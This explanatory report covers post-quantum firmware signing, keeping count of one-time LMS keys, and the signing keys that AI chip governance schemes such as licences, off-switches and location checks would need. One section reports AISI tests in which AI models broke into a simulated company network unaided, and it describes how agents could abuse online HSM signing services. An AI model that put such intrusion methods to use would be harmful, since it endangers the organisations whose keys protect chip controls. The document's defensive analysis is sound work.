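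A chipmaker that generates its key in an HSM and never exports it unencrypted has an important advantage over the Navy of 1967, because its staff have no readable copy of the key to photograph. An insider could still use the HSM to sign malicious firmware. Two-person integrity helps against this only if the second person can tell what the code does, which is much harder than checking that nobody copies a key card.

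## Moving long-lived firmware keys to post-quantum signatures

HSMs, safes and two-person rules protect a secret key only if nobody can calculate it from its public key. A large quantum computer could do that for RSA and elliptic-curve keys, which sign most firmware today. Post-quantum signatures are based on mathematics that should withstand such a computer. Ordinary software can switch to them through an update, but a chip that checks signatures with code in ROM can't, because that code can't be changed once the chip is made.

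### Why a quantum computer would break today's signatures

An attacker can calculate an RSA private key by factoring the public number n. Take n = 55 again. When divided by 55, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9 and so on, until 2²⁰ leaves 1 and the sequence repeats. Halfway through this cycle, 2¹⁰ leaves 34. Because 34² also leaves 1, 34² − 1, or 33 × 35, is a multiple of 55. The secret primes are the largest number that divides both 33 and 55, which is 11, and the largest that divides both 35 and 55, which is 5. If a starting number (here 2) does not work, the attacker tries another.

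For a 2,048-bit n, the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the repeat quickly. A similar method recovers an elliptic-curve key d from the public point d × G. Longer keys of the same types are not a solution, according to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. The best known quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a file that matches a given 256-bit hash.

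No public quantum computer comes close to breaking a real key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, lists 21 as the largest number that a quantum computer has factored with Shor's algorithm. It also cites a 2025 estimate that a machine with fewer than a million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key.

### What the 2026 factoring records threaten

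Ordinary computers have also become better at factoring. In September 2026, two researchers working with AI agents broke the 829-bit record, which had stood since 2020. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with its model Claude (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). The agents adapted existing software to run on GPUs and did not find a faster mathematical method. Factoring the 896-bit number took about 30 GPU-years of computing over ten days.

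The tracking website estimates that a 1,024-bit key would take roughly 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do that in about a month. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents made attacks on such keys even cheaper in November. Any old device that trusts a 1,024-bit firmware key is therefore vulnerable to attack by a state or a large company.

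The factoring records do not threaten 2,048-bit RSA keys. Factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring the 896-bit number, or about 100,000 years on ten million GPUs. This extrapolation is rough, but even if it overstates the work by a factor of 1,000, factoring a key would still be impractical. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers these keys safe from ordinary computers. The records do not affect elliptic-curve keys, which do not depend on factoring.

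A more recent announcement makes both types of key look less secure. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that unreleased AI models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they urged everyone to move to those standards faster. This suggests that RSA or elliptic curves may be affected, though outsiders cannot tell which, or how badly. Both companies now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously intended.

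### Why firmware has to move first

Suppose a chipmaker finishes the design of a ROM in 2026, sells the chip from 2028 to 2031, and has customers who use it until 2041. The signature check then has to resist forgery for 15 years after the design is finished. An attacker needs no access to the signing room, because the public key usually travels with every firmware image. Anyone can save a copy now and calculate the secret key once a large enough quantum computer exists.

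*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) warns that attackers can collect signatures today and attack them later. For firmware, this matters only if chips still accept the old key when the attack succeeds. A maker that replaces both the key and the signature check before then loses nothing by using RSA in the meantime. Encryption is different, because a message encrypted today may still need to be secret when someone breaks the encryption. The NSA treats firmware as urgent because makers often cannot replace the signature check.

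| Authority | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 2025 | Vendors should support and prefer post-quantum signatures for firmware and software |
| NSA | 2027 | New national security systems should use post-quantum algorithms |
| NSA | 2030 | Firmware and software signing should use only post-quantum signatures |
| NSA | 2031 | All national security systems should be quantum-resistant |
| NIST | After 2030 | RSA and elliptic-curve signatures become deprecated, meaning still allowed but discouraged |
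| NIST | After 2035 | NIST no longer allows them |
| UK cyber security agency | 2031 and 2035 | Organisations should finish the most important changes, then all of them |
| Australian cyber security agency | End of 2030 | Government systems should stop using RSA and elliptic curves |

The NSA's dates come from CNSA 2.0, its rules for national security systems. Stern (2026) presented the general timeline in slides for the NSA, and Encryption Consulting gives the dates for firmware signing. A chipmaker that wants military sales has to follow the rules, but one that sells only to private customers does not. NIST finalized its own dates in October 2026. On 2 December the NSA advised an immediate transition, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the NSA was referring partly to their discoveries.

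### The available algorithms

| Algorithm | Basis of its security | Signature size | Main drawback | NSA approval for firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS | Hash functions | 1,452 bytes, for a key that can sign 1,024 times | The signer must never lose count of its signatures | Yes |
| XMSS | Hash functions | 2,500 bytes, for a key that can sign 1,024 times | As for LMS, and slower | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Lattices | 4,627 bytes | Newer and more complex mathematics | Yes |
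| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | 7,856 to 17,088 bytes at the lowest security category | Large signatures | No |

By comparison, a signature from the type of elliptic-curve key eMudhra used takes 96 bytes. The ML-DSA size comes from *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) and the SLH-DSA sizes from *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026). A few extra kilobytes rarely matter in a firmware image of several megabytes but can be a problem in a small ROM with little working memory.

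ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum method for attacking the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a panel of cryptographers, found that the method would take vastly more computation to attack ML-DSA than older methods, which are already far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that it does not break lattice cryptography. But the method would become relatively more effective as lattices grew larger, and CIRG expects researchers to improve it soon.

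CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level, combining algorithms with different foundations, and making each one easy to replace. An algorithm in ROM cannot be easily replaced, which is a good reason to prefer hash-based signatures there. Every signature scheme in the table already needs a secure hash function, and a hash-based scheme relies on very little else that could fail later.

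### One hash-based signature, step by step

LMS is built from one-time signatures, in which each key can safely sign only one message. Suppose the message is a single digit from 0 to 3. The signer chooses two random secrets, x and y, hashes each three times and publishes the results. To sign 1, the signer hashes x once and releases the result. The verifier hashes that result twice more and checks that it matches the published value for x.

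That would not be enough, because anyone could hash the released value once more and use it as a signature on the digit 2. To prevent this, the signer uses the second secret, y, to sign a checksum, which is 3 minus the digit. For the digit 1 the checksum is 2, so the signer releases y hashed twice. To forge a signature on the digit 2, an attacker would need y hashed only once, and would have to run the hash function backwards to get it.

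*Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer, 2019) specifies the full scheme. A setting, w, determines how many bits each digit covers. With w = 8, each digit ranges from 0 to 255. A 32-byte hash has 32 such digits, and the checksum adds two, so each one-time key consists of 34 secrets. To let one public key cover many one-time keys, the signer hashes the one-time public keys, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, as in a Certificate Transparency log. Ten levels of pairing make a tree of height 10, which covers 2¹⁰, or 1,024, one-time keys.

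Signing and checking a firmware release then works like this:

1. The HSM takes the next unused one-time key, say number 37, and saves the fact that number 38 comes next.
2. It hashes the firmware together with a random value and the key's number, splits the result into digits and adds the checksum.
3. It hashes each of the 34 secrets as many times as the matching digit requires.
4. It releases the 34 results, the random value, the number 37 and the ten neighbouring hashes that lead to the top of the tree.
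5. The chip hashes the firmware in the same way and completes the 34 chains, which gives it one-time public key 37.
6. It combines that key with the ten neighbouring hashes and compares the result with the public key it trusts.

The signature is 1,452 bytes: 1,088 for the 34 results, 32 for the random value, 320 for the neighbouring hashes, and 12 for the key number and format labels. Some published sizes are slightly larger because the multi-tree format adds a four-byte header, even when there is only one tree.

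A tree of height 10 provides 1,024 one-time keys, which a company signing three releases a week would use up in about six and a half years. Supporting a chip for 15 years would take about 2,350 signatures, so the tree is too small. A tree of height 20 allows 1,048,576 signatures, enough for thousands of years, and makes each signature only 320 bytes longer. The main drawback is the time needed to generate the key, which was about three minutes on the server that McGrew and colleagues used and could be much longer on an HSM.

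The NSA recommends a version of LMS with 24-byte hashes, which shrinks the signature to 900 bytes for a tree of height 10. Fluhrer and Dang (2025) add this version to the LMS specification in *Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* and expect it to be secure enough.

### What happens if a one-time key signs twice

In the example above, signing the digit 1 released x hashed once and y hashed twice. If the signer later uses the same secrets to sign the digit 3, whose checksum is 0, this releases y itself. An attacker can then hash y once, and hash the once-hashed x one more time, to forge a signature on the digit 2. With real LMS keys, a single reuse can make it feasible to forge a signature on other firmware. Chips keep no record of which one-time keys have been used, so they would accept the forged signature.

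The signer must therefore keep an accurate record, called the state, of which one-time keys it has used. Ordinary backups make this difficult. Suppose a company backs up its HSM when the next unused key is number 100, then signs three releases. The HSM breaks, and staff restore the backup. The restored HSM starts again at number 100, so it signs the next release with a one-time key that has already been used. Attackers can get both signatures by downloading the two releases. Two HSMs with copies of the same key would also reuse a one-time key as soon as each signed a different file.

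Even without a backup, a power cut can return the count to an earlier value. A computer often holds new data in temporary memory before writing it to disk. If it releases a signature and loses power before writing the new count, it may reuse that signature's one-time key after it restarts.

### NIST's rules and how to make backups

*Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes* (Cooper, Apon and colleagues, 2020) sets NIST's rules for LMS and XMSS. The signer must keep the key in a hardware device with at least level 3 physical security under FIPS 140. The device must save the new count before it releases a signature or accepts another request, and it must never export the secret key, even in encrypted form.

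The last rule forbids key wrapping, the usual way to back up a signing key. IBM stores its other signing keys as encrypted files. Doing the same with LMS keys would break the rule, and loading an old file could cause the reuse that the rule is meant to prevent.

NIST suggests two alternatives. In one, a company generates a separate key in each of several HSMs and makes its chips accept signatures from any of them. If one HSM fails, the company loses only that HSM's key. This method is simple, but the chips must store all the public keys from the start or have a safe way to add new ones.

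The other option is a tree of trees. A key in one HSM signs the tops of smaller trees that several HSMs have each generated. Chips need to store only the top public key, and no HSM copies a secret. NIST's example is an organisation that needs at most 10,000 signatures. It creates ten small trees in each of two HSMs, and each tree allows 1,024 signatures, so either HSM can make 10,240 signatures alone if the other fails. The organisation should create all 20 trees during the first key ceremony, because it cannot sign any more trees if the HSM with the top key breaks.

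A tree of trees makes signatures about twice as long, and the NSA does not allow it for national security systems. The NSA mentions backups that transfer keys between devices, provided they prevent reuse. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's ban on exporting keys, and the NSA says it will not grant waivers to national security systems that sign code with hardware NIST has not validated. For a chipmaker that wants to satisfy both agencies, separate keys in separate HSMs are the safest choice.

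Little is public about how operators follow these rules in practice. CHIPS Alliance advises using several HSMs, kept far apart, for some of Caliptra's keys, which matches NIST's first alternative. But this advice does not show whether any chipmaker follows it, or whether anyone has tested what happens when an HSM fails between saving the count and releasing a signature.

### Adoption in chips, HSMs and cloud services

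The open-source designs are further along in adopting post-quantum signatures than most commercial chips, judging by public descriptions. Caliptra requires both an elliptic-curve signature and a post-quantum one, and the chipmaker can choose LMS or ML-DSA-87 for the latter. OpenTitan's ROM can check an elliptic-curve signature together with one from SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA. OpenTitan's signers therefore don't have to keep count of the signatures they make, but the signatures are larger and the NSA has not approved the algorithm.

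Dual signatures protect against a failure of either algorithm. If someone found a flaw in ML-DSA or built a quantum computer large enough to break elliptic-curve signatures, a forger would still need the key for the other algorithm. This works only if the chip requires both signatures, because a chip that accepted either one would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm. The drawback is that the company must guard two keys for every release, and losing either would stop it from signing.

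Validated LMS and XMSS products were available by December 2024, according to the NSA. In 2025 the HSM makers Thales and Entrust added ML-DSA to their devices' firmware. Google Cloud previewed ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signing in February 2025, at first with keys in software, and AWS added ML-DSA to its shared key-management service in June.

These cloud services had good reason to begin with algorithms that don't require keeping count of signatures. Both services let many HSMs load the same key, which would be dangerous for LMS unless all the HSMs shared a perfectly reliable counter. The NSA likewise considers ML-DSA a reasonable choice for companies that sign in several places or need more signatures than one LMS key allows.

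According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, ML-DSA is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, such as the timing attack on the YubiKey. These attacks threaten the HSM that signs the firmware, since the chip that checks the signature doesn't hold the private key. A chipmaker that chooses ML-DSA for its root key therefore depends on how well the HSM's maker has kept the signing calculation from leaking information about the key. With LMS, it depends more on the HSM keeping an accurate count of the one-time keys it has used.

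## What AI chip governance would require of a signing key

Proposals for governing AI chips differ in how often they would use a signing key and in what a forged signature could do. One key might sign four policy updates a year, while another might have to sign thousands of permissions every second. A forged signature could misreport the location of one chip or remove the limits from a million chips.

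### Usage licences

In 2024, CNAS proposed that AI chips should need an operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Similar licences already exist commercially. For example, Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip features (O'Gara, Kulp et al., *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

Petrie's 2024 paper describes a version that a chipmaker could deliver in a firmware update. Each licence, signed by a regulator, contains a chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip then does the following:

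1. It checks that the signature is the regulator's, that the ID is its own, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used.
2. It records the number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It counts down as it works, and halts at zero until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week, so a regulator overseeing a million chips would sign about 54 million licences a year.

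The regulator may have to issue longer licences because a chip can record only a limited number of used ones. Fuses are the safest place to record them, and Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a five-year life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, which would also let a smuggled chip run for longer. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply, much as an iPhone does during an installation.

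A thief with the regulator's key could write licences for any chip. The regulator could switch to a new key, but each chip would need a firmware update to make the change, and an owner with forged licences would have no reason to install one. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two-thirds of an approved group, though this would not protect against theft of the chipmaker's more powerful firmware key.

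### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would control everything that passes in and out of the chip. This processor's firmware could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. The processor would block the chip unless the owner regularly installed a firmware update, for instance every three months.

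One signed update could serve every device of the same design, so the signers might need only four routine signatures a year. They could make these in a key ceremony, which could require a quorum of states if states agreed to share control. If five of seven states had to sign, any five could change the rules, but any three could stop every chip within about three months by refusing to sign.

Compulsory updates would solve the problem of owners declining to install a new licence key, because chips without it would stop working. But compulsory updates would not help if someone stole the key that signs them, because the thief could sign new updates indefinitely and replace the rules on any device that trusted the key.

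Each device would also have its own secret key for signing claims about its work, for example that a model took less than a stated amount of computation. Someone who extracted this key could make false claims in that device's name. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is good enough for checking such claims, because tampering with many devices would be noticed. Enforcing limits on future use would also require the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker could bypass those limits.

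### Embedded off-switches

Petrie's 2025 design builds thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as routing data, and stops it when the block has no current licence. To get a licence, the block generates a nonce, and the authorising body signs a licence valid only for that nonce.

This would take a very large number of signatures. In Petrie's example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Over five years, the total is 3.65 trillion (the paper's figure is ten times too high, but this does not affect its argument). The authoriser could combine all the nonces from one chip in a hash tree and cover them with a single signature. This would cut the rate to about 23 a second, but each block would need extra circuitry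 to check its place in the tree.

The large number of blocks protects against physical attack, because an intruder would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. It does not protect against key theft if all the blocks trust the same key. The public key is part of the circuit and nobody can replace it after manufacture, so a thief could unlock those chips for as long as they worked. Besides HSMs and a quorum, Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips. With ten equal batches, one theft would expose a tenth of the chips.

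The blocks in the main design store no secrets, so attackers have nothing to extract. But this also means a nonce does not show which chip it came from. An approved owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips and use some of its licences on them. The authoriser could limit the damage by capping how many licences each owner receives.

### Location verification

To check where a chip is, a server in a known place sends it a random challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key and replies, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the location.

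Each chip would sign its answers to challenges with its own key, and no regulator's key would be used to sign anything. A million chips answering one challenge a day would make 365 million signatures a year. Copying one chip's key would hide only that chip. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the owner could put the copied key in another device in a permitted country, which would answer challenges in place of the smuggled chip.

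A thief who stole the factory key that certifies chips' identities could certify a false key for any chip. The chipmaker could prevent this by recording every chip's public key during manufacture and rejecting any key not on the list. A stolen firmware-signing key would still be dangerous, because on some designs firmware signed with it might be able to read the chip's secret key.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's tools

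Of these proposals, location verification is the closest to becoming a legal requirement, through the US Chip Security Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. Software, firmware or hardware could meet the requirement, but so could periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the government could carry out this version without creating a governance key.

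On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill still needed final votes in both chambers as of 9 December. Bloomberg expected it to pass within days.

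In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act. According to Foster, NVIDIA's staff said in private "of course we can do this" but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

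NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it was developing optional monitoring software for data-centre operators, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location. The software would help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

In 2021 NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs, which Petrie thinks was probably harder than counting clock cycles. NVIDIA then accidentally released a driver containing internal development code that removed the limit on one model, so nobody had to steal a key to defeat the restriction on that model.

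### An adversary who owns the chips

These proposals assume different attackers. CNAS distinguishes settings in which the chip's holder is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. Petrie's 2025 design is mainly meant to stop a secret non-state project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and Petrie treats a hostile state as a more ambitious case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a design meant to withstand attacks by states.

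A state that owns the chips can open them in its own laboratory and destroy as many as it needs to learn how they work. Petrie adds that the state might have people inside the companies that design or manufacture the chips, and might know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. It could also try to get an employee of the chipmaker to put a backdoor in genuine firmware.

A state could gain far more from a forged signature than an ordinary criminal could. Fox Tempest's customers paid up to $9,000 to have malware signed. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a cluster of 10,000 chips is worth $300 million, and a stolen licence key could make the whole cluster usable. The state might value the AI system it builds with the cluster more than the hardware.

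Revocation is also much less effective when the state owns the chips, because it will refuse any update that blocks its forged licences. It can keep the chips offline so that nobody sees what they are running.

### AI agents and online signing services

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and that its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had not planted a way in, and the network had protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators.

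Several test conditions helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and no security team was watching for intruders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that a Windows feature that protects passwords was off and a router error let the models reach internal systems too easily. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services. However, the models started without login credentials and had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

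The models were trying to recover an administrator's password hash, so the test did not measure whether they could get a signature from an HSM. But an intruder with administrator rights can often take over the accounts and build servers that send requests to an HSM. AI agents make it cheap to try this against every organisation that can request signatures. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 1,000 attempts would come to $168,000, a small sum for a state. Defenders can use the same agents to test their own networks, but they also have to fix the weaknesses the agents find.

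The threat is greatest for keys that must stay online, such as the key for a service that issues weekly licences to a million chips and has to answer requests automatically. A key kept in a safe and used in a signing ceremony four times a year is less exposed because an agent cannot open the safe, although the agent might alter the firmware before staff bring its hash to the ceremony.

A licence service has one advantage over a firmware-signing service, because a licence is short and has a fixed format that an HSM can check. Custom code inside the HSM could compare each request with a protected register of chips and refuse to sign more than one licence per chip per week. An intruder who controlled the surrounding network could then get few licences beyond those approved chips were already due.

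### How the requirements compare

The figures for governance keys below assume a million chips and use the examples above. Those for existing keys are rough estimates.

| Key | Signatures per year | Working life | Main adversary | How soon a signature must arrive | Can the signer replace the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline CA root | A few | Often more than ten years | Criminals and spies who want to impersonate others | Days or weeks | Yes, through software updates |
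| Firmware key | About 360 for 30 products | As long as the chips | Intruders who attack the chips' owners | Hours, for an urgent fix | Only with spares that the chips already trust |
| Apple's per-device signing service | Probably hundreds of millions | Undisclosed | Attackers, and owners who want old versions | Seconds | Undisclosed |
| Regulator's licence key | About 54 million | Until a firmware update replaces it | A smuggler or state that holds the chips | About a week | Yes, but the chip's owner can refuse the update |
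| Key for flexible guarantees | About four | Possibly as long as the chips | A state that owns the chips | Three months | Depends on the design |
| Off-switch licence key | About 730 billion | As long as the chips | A $1 billion secret project, or a state | Half a day, or a few days with longer licences | No |
| Chips' own location keys | 365 million, spread over a million keys | As long as the chip | A smuggler or state that holds the chip | Milliseconds | Probably only with a new chip |

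The off-switch key combines the hardest requirements. It must be online, like the key behind Apple's service, but it is as permanent as a key in a chip's fuses and must withstand a much stronger adversary. The key for flexible guarantees is the most similar to an offline CA root, so it would be the best fit for existing key ceremonies.

### The chance that at least one key fails

Small yearly risks add up over the life of a chip. Nobody has measured the real rate at which signing keys are compromised, but if a key had a 1% chance of compromise each year, the chance that it would be compromised within ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%.

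Suppose five chipmakers each have their own firmware key with the same independent risk. All five keys survive with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so there is a 39.5% chance that at least one fails. A state that wanted to escape a treaty might need only one failed key, if it owned enough of that company's chips.

A quorum has the opposite effect. If five organisations hold separate keys and each chip requires signatures from any three, an attacker has to compromise three keys. The table shows how the results depend on the assumed yearly risk:

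| Assumed yearly risk per key | One key fails within ten years | At least one of five fails | At least three of five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.75% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 32% |

The last column assumes that nobody replaces a compromised key, which makes it too pessimistic if the organisations notice thefts. It also assumes that the failures are independent, which is probably a more serious error and makes it too optimistic. A single flaw could expose the keys of five organisations that used the same model of HSM, and a state that set out to get three keys would keep trying after it got the first.

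### Advocates and critics

Advocates think existing security features are good enough for a start. Petrie (2024) infers from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100, an AI chip from 2022, has the most important of these, including firmware checks and protection against reinstalling old versions. Petrie estimates that a robust version of the licensing firmware would take about six months to develop. Owners could still attack the chips physically, but repeating a delicate attack on thousands of them would be expensive.

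*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents firmware features as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not as perfect security or a replacement for export controls. CNAS recommends starting with firmware licences on exports to risky destinations, then adding features that reveal tampering, and eventually full tamper-proofing. It estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes country-level location checks as ready to implement, but calls for more research before anyone relies on hardware when the stakes are higher.

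This argument is persuasive when applied to smugglers, who need chips that work reliably and can be resold. It is weaker when applied to a state with a stolen firmware key, because the state can install the same forged firmware on every chip that trusts the key, so the cost of physical attacks no longer matters.

Critics object that these mechanisms would create a single point of failure. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in an August 2025 blog post that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA's firmware key is already one such point of failure, but usage licences would make it more valuable to steal and would add a second key that can stop chips from working. If an attack took down a service that issues weekly licences, honest owners' chips would start to halt within days unless the owners had spare licences. Petrie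 suggests backup channels for off-switch licences, including satellite links and physical delivery.

Foreign buyers might also fear that the United States would withhold licences during a dispute, even if nobody stole a key. CNAS cites the Clipper chip, an NSA encryption device with a built-in back door for officials, as an example to avoid. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes open designs that anyone can audit and the option of shared control to reassure buyers. An open design would let a buyer check which public keys a chip trusts, but not who has copies of the matching secret keys.
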